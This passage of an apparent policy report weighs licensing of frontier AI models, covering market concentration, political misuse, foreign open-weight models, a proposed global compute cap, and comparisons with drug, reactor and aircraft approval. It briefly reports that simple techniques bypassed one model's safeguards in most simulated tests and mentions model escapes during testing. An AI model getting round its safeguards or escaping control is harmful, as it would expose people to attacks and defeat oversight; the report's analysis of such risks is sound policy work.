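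In 2023, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* that the falling cost of training would make it impossible to restrict powerful models to a few organisations. They also thought that such concentration would be dangerous. If thousands of products relied on the same few models, one flaw could affect them all, and a job applicant wrongly rejected by one model might be rejected everywhere. Instead of licensing, they favoured strengthening society's defences against misuse.

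Their prediction about proliferation has held up fairly well, since Chinese developers now publish the weights of models not far behind the American frontier. But a licence that only delayed the spread of a dangerous ability could still be worthwhile, because it would give defenders time. The argument about shared flaws applies to any concentrated market, licensed or not, and is a reason not to concentrate the market further.

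Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, was more concerned about the concentration of power. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to the proposals of Anderljung and colleagues, he argued that licensing would give a few companies and governments full access to the strongest models while everyone else got restricted versions, and that this imbalance would worsen as AI became more powerful. Howard wanted governments to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development.

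A licence could reduce this imbalance by setting conditions on how companies use their models internally. Even without licensing, only a few companies could afford the compute to build the strongest models, and they could choose not to share them.

Open-weight developers face a further barrier because they cannot meet conditions that require monitoring users or recalling a model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to benefit from the scrutiny. The warnings may still be right, but this commercial interest is a good reason to seek evidence from people who do not sell models.

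Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that smaller and open-source laboratories feared the August framework for voluntary reviews would entrench government-approved closed models. The framework appeared to leave out open-weight models. This would spare their developers a review, but some argued that customers would then prefer the approved alternatives. Companies that worked with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. A licensing law could reduce this problem by letting any developer apply for a review on published terms.

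### Evidence from other markets

Licensing usually reduces entry. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung compared occupations on either side of American state borders in *How Much of Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?* (2019), and found that licensing an occupation cut the number of workers in it by 17 to 27 per cent on average. This is only a loose guide to AI, because an AI company, unlike a trainee barber, can spread the cost of a licence over millions of customers.

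Cement is a closer comparison, since the industry consists of a few companies with very expensive plants. In *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (2012), the economist Stephen Ryan found that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act greatly increased the cost of entering the market, and that the loss of competition cost between $810 million and $3.2 billion. Existing firms gained because they faced fewer new rivals, though an analysis that counted only the cost of compliance would have concluded that the rules hurt them. Ryan did not count the benefits of cleaner air, so his result does not show that the rules were a mistake.

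Rules that require no licence can have the same effect. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues found in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that after Europe's privacy law took effect, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and half as many new apps entered. Replacing an AI licence with heavy duties after release might therefore not protect start-ups.

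Kahn replies to Sacks that San Francisco regulates restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. But a city with 3,000 restaurants can lose a few without much harm to competition. If only five or so companies can build frontier models, deterring a sixth would harm competition much more.

### How a law could protect newcomers

The most direct protection is a high threshold. Under the earlier assumptions about chips and prices, a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP training run costs about $14 million, so $20 million of compliance work would more than double the cost. A 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run costs about $140 million, and the same work would add about a seventh. Sacks wrote in October that some of the ideas in Anthropic's draft bill "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", as 24/7 Wall St. recorded. Much of his disagreement with Anthropic over that bill is therefore about which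 companies it should cover.

Amodei says that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, mostly by exempting firms with low revenue or training costs. An exemption protects a start-up while it is small, but ends when the start-up is about to become a serious rival. A law could give a company a year to meet the paperwork requirements after it first crosses the threshold, while applying security and dangerous-capability tests at once. The regulator could also do the testing itself at no charge. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster than building up an industry of private assessors.

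Fees could rise with revenue. A levy of 0.2 per cent of revenue would raise $130 million from Anthropic alone, more than the estimated budget. A start-up with $50 million in revenue would pay $100,000.

Published standards also help newcomers, who have no earlier applications to learn from. Ariel Stern found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) that the first company to apply with a new kind of medical device waited 34 per cent longer for approval than those that followed. Small firms were less likely to go first. The technology's novelty explained little of the delay, which shrank considerably when the regulator published objective guidelines. An AI regulator could publish its reasons for each decision, with the dangerous details removed, so that later applicants would know what had worked. Outside reviewers could then check whether it had treated large and small developers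 alike.

### Political misuse

A regulator that resists the companies might still give in to politicians. Industry capture would usually make it too lenient towards established firms, but a president might use the same powers to punish one of them, reward a donor or influence models' answers to voters' questions about the government. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. That order covered only government purchases, but a licensing authority with vague powers could impose similar conditions on every frontier model.

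A body that exists mainly by executive decision has little protection, as CAISI's recent history shows. In 2025 the Commerce Secretary turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings. By November the centre, evidently under a new name, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its staff were also reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

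Personal contacts with officials also mattered in the dispute over Anthropic's models. Amazon took its concerns to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. A small company without such contacts might have waited longer.

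*The Regulation of Entry* (Simeon Djankov, Rafael La Porta and colleagues, 2002) compared the rules for starting a business in 85 countries. Countries with heavier rules had more corruption but did not have better products. The comparison cannot prove that the rules caused the corruption, since corrupt officials may also create rules to collect bribes. Either way, an official who controls a permit worth billions of dollars could demand a bribe for it.

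Some protections against capture make political misuse easier, and vice versa. If Congress sets the regulator's budget each year, politicians can threaten to cut it, but if the industry funds the regulator through fees, the regulator may become reluctant to upset the industry. Giving the president more control makes someone answerable to voters for the regulator's failures, but also makes it easier to use licensing decisions against political opponents.

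Putting the regulator's duties into law would help. Transformer argues that this would protect CAISI from political influence. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, also recommends protecting CAISI from political turnover. In June a House committee approved a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A licensing statute should go further by listing the only grounds for refusing a licence, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and forbidding officials to consider a model's political views. It could also require officials to record every contact with the White House or a company about a pending application and publish the record with the decision.

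## Developers and models in other countries

A country's licensing authority, however well designed, can enforce its orders only within that country. Critics conclude that licences would slow domestic developers while foreign ones carried on, and that people could still download foreign open-weight models. Daniel Castro made the first of these arguments against the Sanders–Casar bill, and a similar worry is one reason Amodei rejects a complete pause.

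The objection combines two effects. One is that licensing slows a country's developers relative to their foreign rivals, so the country loses its lead. The other is leakage, a term borrowed from climate policy, in which the activity a law restricts continues abroad and still harms the country that restricted it. Leakage would matter even to a country with no AI developers of its own.

### How much of a lead a licence costs

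A licence that delays releases does less damage to a country's lead in AI than one that slows research. Suppose American developers are four months ahead of their rivals and both sides progress at the same speed. If a regulator takes 90 days to review each model while the developers work on the next one, their public lead falls to about one month and stays there, but their best internal models remain four months ahead. If conditions on training and internal use instead slow American research by 10 per cent, the lead shrinks by 1.2 months every year and disappears after three years and four months.

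This calculation assumes that the rivals progress independently of the leaders, which they do not. Chinese developers can read American research and distil American models, so they might also slow down if the leaders did. The lead would then last longer than the example suggests, though it is unclear how much longer.

### The gap in late 2026

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so comparing them with closed models gives a rough measure of both effects. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka took the best open-weight model's score on a general index and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Britain's AI Security Institute made a similar comparison for hacking in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), as did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI and CAISI have published broader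 estimates.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, with the best public closed models | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, December 2026 | Open-weight and closed models at hacking | 4–7 months in July, broadly unchanged since |
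| Barry, autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3, from China's Z.ai, with closed models at hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, undated | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 with the leading American models | 8 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different abilities, and CAISI also used some private tests. All of them probably understate the lead of the American laboratories, which have not released their strongest models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months and calculates that closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If an open-weight model could manage a seven-hour task, the best closed model could manage one of about 12 hours.

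The gap at a given moment is also a poor guide to how quickly a particular ability will spread. In July, British and American government testers gave Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Yet by December, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well in three new simulated networks as Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was released in June.

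American companies have a much larger lead in hardware. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that about three quarters of the computing power in their data set was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The data are from March 2025 and cover perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, so the shares are approximate. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced AI chip Chinese companies could buy under licence, and he thought China's own chips were probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

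Chinese developers have come within months of the best American models with far fewer chips. More chips would still let American companies run more experiments and serve more customers. But a country would be making a mistake if it planned a licensing law on the assumption that foreign developers lacked the hardware to catch up.

### What leaks and what does not

Anthropic's staged release of Mythos Preview suggests what a delay can achieve. The company announced the model in April and gave access only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By September, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was also very good at building complete cyberattacks on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time in simulated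 tests. Its authors work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the government testers had also found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

The restriction on Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders about five months. This helps if they repair the flaws in that time, not just find them. A delay would help less against biological weapons, because nobody can distribute immunity the way they distribute a software update.

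Leakage weakens the case for licensing mainly where the danger is misuse by customers. A development licence aimed at preventing theft of models and escapes during tests is still worth considering on the same grounds as before, because those dangers exist inside American companies whatever happens in China. Such a licence might even protect America's lead, since the theft of a model would eliminate it at once.

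### Conditions on selling at home

One reply to the objection that licensing puts domestic developers at a disadvantage is to require a licence for every model sold in the country, wherever the developer trained it. Foreign companies would then face the same costs as domestic ones when competing for the same customers. The EU's AI Act already applies to foreign developers that put models on the European market, and China requires approval for public chatbots.

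A licensing rule would work well against a foreign company that sold access through an API, because the government could block its payments and contracts. The law could also bar cloud companies from hosting unlicensed open-weight models, which would keep most businesses from using them. But a criminal could still download the weights from a foreign website and run them on rented or privately owned chips. The rule would therefore protect domestic developers from unfair competition much better than it would protect the public from misuse.

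The rule would also take cheap models away from law-abiding users. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that in July Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a comparison of text models while costing 40 per cent less. The rule would not help American companies selling in Brazil or Indonesia, where their Chinese rivals would need no American licence. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that America, having bet on frontier models, could already be losing ground to cheaper open ones.

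### Conditions on chip exports

The United States could also sell advanced chips only to countries that license their own developers, or to data centres that accept the same conditions as American ones. This would most affect countries that want large data centres but have no chip industry, since their governments would have to choose between lax rules and American chips.

China is a harder case because a threat to withhold chips has little effect there. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200, which he attributed to the country's effort to build its own chips. Smuggling and remote rental weaken the threat further, and chip controls can't stop anyone from running model weights that are already public.

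### Recognising each other's licences

Under mutual recognition, a model licensed in one country could be sold in another without a second review. Developers would save time and lose less of any lead over competitors, because they would not have to wait for approval separately in each market. A small country could also rely on another country's regulator if it has more staff.

Under mutual recognition, a weak test in one country can let a dangerous model into all the others. Suppose three countries each use a test that catches 90 per cent of dangerous models, and that their tests fail independently. If a developer needed approval from all three, a dangerous model would have a one-in-1,000 chance of passing. If approval from any one were enough and the developer could try each in turn, the chance would be 27 per cent. The members could prevent developers from trying one country after another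 by sharing refusals and treating a rejection in one country as a rejection in all.

Governments would also need to agree on which models require a licence, and at present they do not. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that only two of the twenty, the European Union and South Korea, use a numerical trigger. Most of the others that define the models they regulate use a written description or name the kind of content a model produces. The twenty address much the same subjects but differ on nearly everything else. A first agreement could therefore cover test results instead of licences, with each regulator accepting the others' evidence but making its own decision.

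### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation inspect governments instead of companies. It would certify countries whose regulators met agreed standards of oversight. Certified countries could then ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and stop exporting specialised chips to them. Certification could require a country to apply both rules, so each newly certified country would add to the pressure on the rest.

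The proposal is modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' defences against money laundering and publishes lists of those that fall short. Banks treat business with listed countries as risky, which gives their governments a reason to improve. An AI organisation working this way would examine only the regulator, so it would not need to see a company's model weights or trade secrets. Governments that would never admit foreign inspectors to their laboratories might therefore accept it.

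The import ban is the main difficulty. If engineers use AI to design a car and its maker uses AI to schedule the factory, the car arguably counts as made with AI, and most manufactured goods would soon count too. Certified countries would have to limit the ban to products such as software and AI services, or stop much of their trade with an uncertified China, which few governments would do. The ban would also miss open weights, which cross borders without a sale. An organisation could refuse to certify a country that allowed dangerous releases, but only after the first one.

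### The strictest version: a global cap

An agreement that covered every country would remove both the lost lead and most of the leakage. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out such an agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its controls are much more detailed than those in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft partly modelled on treaties about nuclear and chemical weapons. A council led by the United States and China would run the 2025 agreement, and other countries would be persuaded or pressured to join.

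The draft would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a hundredth of the usual American threshold. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but not for smaller ones. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so it would be illegal for a company to train it again under the draft.

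Governments would search for existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 of the AI chips widely used in 2023, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips so they could check whether owners were running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and almost five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. A hidden cluster of that size could therefore complete a training run that required approval, but would need years to complete a forbidden one.

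Like any fixed threshold, this one would restrict less as algorithms improved. If efficiency tripled every year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then after four years those 16 chips could match a present-day run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about three weeks. The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine the inspections. Intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers would help enforce the ban. The paper estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research.

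Research on training methods is the hardest part to verify. A computing cluster uses a lot of power and occupies a building, whereas a new training method may be a few pages of code. Tracking researchers will also reveal less as AI models do more of the research.

Members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions against a country that broke the rules or refused to join, and could go on to disrupt its AI work. The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that it would mean giving up useful AI, end the United States' lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They consider a 10 per cent chance of human extinction bad enough to justify all this, and they acknowledge that the political will does not exist.

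Their own estimates support part of the competitiveness objection. They thought a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a joint pause with China might gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. Most of the lag estimates from late 2026 are about six months or less. A cap would also come too late to restrict models already published, because their weights would remain on private computers around the world.

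### Where diplomacy stands

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Both governments announced the agreement, China's through Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). According to the Chinese account of the talks, described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. But Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough to report through the channel.

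Bessent said in November that the US and China would use their AI dialogue to share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by 17 November there was still no public account of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that week, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. That agreement does not cover how companies train or release models.

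Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", to be concluded during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
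- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a report by Politico, describes American reservations and a very tight timetable.

Neither effort yet includes a licence, a compute limit, a right to inspect chips or laboratories, or a penalty for a country that breaks its commitments. Neither covers what a government should do about a dangerous open-weight model published on its territory, which is where leakage begins. The third British aim comes closest to licensing, because regulators would need some common standard for independent checks before they could accept each other's test results. Shared testing methods between the United States and China would help for the same reason.

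Britain also has no law requiring its own developers to comply. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces such a law. If other governments also wait, none of them will have a working licence for the others to recognise.

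## How medicines, nuclear plants and aircraft are approved

Other dangerous industries have needed licences for decades, and advocates of AI licensing usually point to one of three. At the 2023 Senate hearing, Lindsey Graham cited nuclear plants and Gary Marcus cited medicines, while *Certified Safe* starts from aircraft. In October 2026 the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called for an approval system like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. Hinton said it takes roughly $1 billion of work to convince the FDA that a new drug is safe, and that AI companies should have to do at least as much, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026).

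### Medicines

After testing a new drug on animals, an American company needs clearance to give it to people. It applies to the FDA and may start 30 days later unless the agency objects. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) counts more than 3,000 of these applications in 2025. The trials then expose more people at each step. The FDA's guide to drug development gives these typical figures:

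| Phase | People | Length | Main question | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 | Several months | What dose can people tolerate? | 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Does it seem to work, and what are the side effects? | 33% |
| 3 | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | 25–30% |

Multiplying the figures in the last column gives 6 or 7 approvals for every 100 drugs that enter human trials. Most failures therefore come before the company applies for permission to sell the drug, as does most of the expense. Studies put the typical cost of developing a drug at around $1 billion or more, including spending on drugs that fail, while the application fee was about $4.7 million in the 2026 fiscal year.

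The FDA usually takes 10 to 12 months to review an application, and a new voucher programme aims to cut this to one or two months for drugs that serve national priorities. In 2025 the agency approved 46 novel drugs and sent 19 rejection letters, so about 71 per cent of these decisions were approvals. A company whose application is rejected can correct the problems and apply again. The FDA says it approved 85 per cent of the 46 on the first attempt, but this overstates an applicant's chances because it leaves out drugs that have not been approved.

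Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. A reaction that never appears in a trial of 3,000 people could still affect up to about one patient in 1,000, by the rule given earlier for limited releases of AI models, or 10,000 of ten million later patients. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after five years on sale, and a team led by an FDA scientist estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The FDA therefore collects reports of side effects and often asks for further trials after approval, but companies are slow to finish them. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 post-approval commitments five years later.

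Congress created this system in response to disasters. In 1937 more than 100 people died from a liquid medicine that an American company had checked for flavour, appearance and smell but not for toxicity. *Certified Safe* describes the 1938 law that followed, which required companies to submit evidence of safety but let a drug go on sale if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Under Amodei's proposed power to block models, release would also be the default. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. *Certified Safe* counts 17 in the United States. In 1962 Congress extended the FDA's deadline to 180 days and required companies to prove that new drugs worked.

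### What drug delays cost

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the 1962 law had done more harm than good. The number of new drugs introduced each year fell from about 40 before the law to about 16 afterwards. Peltzman estimated that the lost benefits, minus the money patients saved by avoiding useless drugs, were equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

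Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that other countries had seen one too. In a 1978 study, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas found that research productivity had fallen in both the United States and Britain, but more in the United States. Regulation therefore probably caused part of the fall. Britain also got many drugs years earlier, which usually helped patients. Practolol, though, a heart drug that the United States never approved, damaged some British patients' eyes before its maker withdrew it from general use in the 1970s.

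Better evidence comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even when they attributed all the harm from drugs later withdrawn to the law, they estimated a loss of at most about 56,000 years. This suggests that hiring more reviewers can cut delay without cancelling the benefit of review.

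Deadlines can also lead to hasty decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely as others to be withdrawn for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, a 90-day limit on AI reviews would require enough testers to finish on time, or officials would approve some models mainly because time had run out.

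The best standard of proof also depends on the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated how large a chance of approving a useless drug the agency should accept. The usual limit in a trial is 2.5 per cent, but they found that it should be above 20 per cent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and nearer 1 per cent for some milder conditions. An AI regulator would have the same reason to vary its standard, since mistakenly refusing a model that would help defend hospitals against hackers would harm the public more than mistakenly refusing one that would write advertisements.

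### Nuclear plants

A company that wants to build a reactor in the United States can follow one of two older routes, which Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) calls two-step and one-step licensing. In the two-step process, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grants a construction permit and later decides on a separate operating licence. In the one-step process, a combined licence covers construction and operation. The company also needs permission to hold nuclear fuel, and everyone who works the reactor's controls needs a personal licence.

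Two-step licensing lets a company start building before it has settled every detail, but the company may never get to use what it builds. The Shoreham plant near New York cost about $6 billion and never ran commercially, largely because local authorities refused to take part in an evacuation plan. AI developers would face the same risk if they needed one licence to develop a model and another to deploy it. A combined licence avoids this risk by settling most questions before construction. This is possible for a reactor because engineers can calculate how a finished design will behave, but AI developers cannot calculate how a model will behave before they train it.

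Applications to build new reactors are rare. In a wave starting in 2007, companies submitted 18 applications for combined licences covering 28 reactors. The NRC approved eight, covering 14 reactors, and the companies have finished only two of those reactors, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC seldom refuses an application outright. Most of the other applicants suspended or withdrew their plans, often because cheap natural gas had made nuclear power unprofitable. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said its application to certify one design cost more than $500 million and took more than two million hours of work. The NRC's technical review then took about three and a half years.

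### The American changes of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Executive Order 14300 also called for a "wholesale revision" of its rules, as K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes. The main changes so far are:

- **Another route to a licence.** Since 29 April 2026 applicants have been able to choose a third set of rules that suits any type of reactor, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and application costs to fall by perhaps half, NEI Magazine reports.
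- **Evidence from government reactors.** Applicants may use test data from demonstration reactors run under the Energy Department or the Department of War, but must explain how the commercial plant differs (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) gives the details).
- **Earlier hearings.** Opponents of a plant can demand a hearing, which often used to take years. Hearings in new cases will start while staff are still reviewing the application and should usually end within about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule* (2026).
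- **A narrower role for outside experts.** An independent committee that advises the NRC on safety will concentrate on new technologies and the most serious issues, Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role* (2026) reports.

A broader proposal, which Patel (2026) describes in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, runs to 553 pages.

Nuclear reviews have become faster. The NRC (2026) approved a small reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee after 14 months. In November it issued its third permit of the year for an advanced reactor project, a four-reactor plant at a Dow chemical site in Texas, after 18 months. The plant still needs an operating licence (Newsroom America, *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years*, 2026). None of these reactors has started up, so it is too early to judge whether the faster reviews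 are as thorough. It is also unclear how much licensing was holding the industry back. August's *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump* (2026) reports that Dow said getting the permit did not mean it had decided to build.

The same administration has weakened the NRC's independence. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a reason. An AI commission modelled on the NRC would be no better protected from the president.

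### Whether regulation made nuclear power expensive

American reactors became much more expensive in the 1970s and 1980s. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that changing safety rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, partly because builders had to redo finished work. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) found that more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The two explanations overlap, since stricter rules require more supervision. But licensing does not have to drive costs up, since South Korea also licenses its reactors and its costs fell as companies repeatedly built similar designs.

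Vogtle's two new reactors cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate, and started about seven years late. Most of the overrun came after the NRC issued the licence, as the builders struggled with an unfinished design and faulty work.

Strict oversight can also do harm by favouring a dirtier alternative. After safety problems closed two large nuclear plants in the Tennessee Valley in 1985, coal plants replaced most of the lost power. Edson Severnini (2017) found that air pollution rose near the coal plants and that average birth weight fell in the worst-affected places. But nuclear power has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal, even including the Chernobyl disaster, and nobody knows how much of this safety would have survived under lighter rules.

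Changing the rules halfway through a project should be less of a problem for AI than for nuclear plants. A reactor takes many years to build, so its owner may face several sets of rules before it opens, while a training run lasts about three months. A regulator could promise not to change the rules for a run unless it discovered a serious danger.

### Aircraft

A new aircraft design needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The manufacturer and the agency first agree on which rules the design must meet. If the existing rules don't cover a feature of the design, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The manufacturer then flies prototypes under experimental certificates and submits the results. The FAA says certification takes five to nine years for a new type and three to five for a changed version of an existing one. It does not charge American manufacturers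 for the review, so they spend nearly all the money on engineering and test flights. Companies launch only a few new airliners a decade. An approval rate would not be very informative, because manufacturers usually revise a design until it passes or they abandon it.

The type certificate covers only the design. The manufacturer needs a production certificate to build copies, each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, and an airline needs its own certificate covering maintenance, training and operations. If a fault appears later, the FAA can order every owner to fix it or can ground the whole fleet.

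Flying has become extremely safe under this system. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that airlines worldwide had one passenger death for every 13.7 million boardings in 2018–2022, compared with one for every 350,000 in 1968–1977. Certification deserves only part of the credit, because better engines, radar, pilot training and accident investigation also helped. *Certified Safe* counted two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, but that figure is out of date because an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The accident mainly exposed problems in air traffic management, which aircraft certificates don't cover.

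### The Boeing 737 MAX

The clearest recent failure of aircraft certification involved software. Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, so Boeing added a program that could push the nose down automatically. The program relied on a single sensor, and faulty readings led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

Boeing had sought approval for the MAX as a modified version of a design the FAA first certified in 1967. This saved time and spared airlines much of the cost of retraining their pilots. During development, Boeing made the program considerably more powerful, but some of the FAA officials who needed to know about the change did not. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the agency. An AI developer could exploit the same weakness by describing a much more capable model as an update to a licensed one.

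Boeing employees had also done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. This was normal practice, because the FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner. Government auditors have reported that company employees and other outsiders carry out more than 90 per cent of the FAA's certification work. These people know the aircraft well, but a congressional investigation found that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had kept concerns from it. In 2020 Congress limited how far the agency could delegate decisions about critical features, and required manufacturers to disclose more about them.

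An AI regulator would also be tempted to let companies test their own models, since the best testers work for them. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the administration would converge on an industry-funded regulator like FINRA. The 737 MAX suggests that companies could safely do routine tests themselves, but that officials should check any feature whose failure could cause a disaster.

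The FAA made a separate mistake after the first crash. An internal analysis estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the fault. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months after the analysis. Officials had the power to ground the aircraft but were reluctant to disrupt airlines that relied on it. A regulator might hesitate in the same way before suspending an AI model that thousands of businesses use.

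### How these permissions map onto AI

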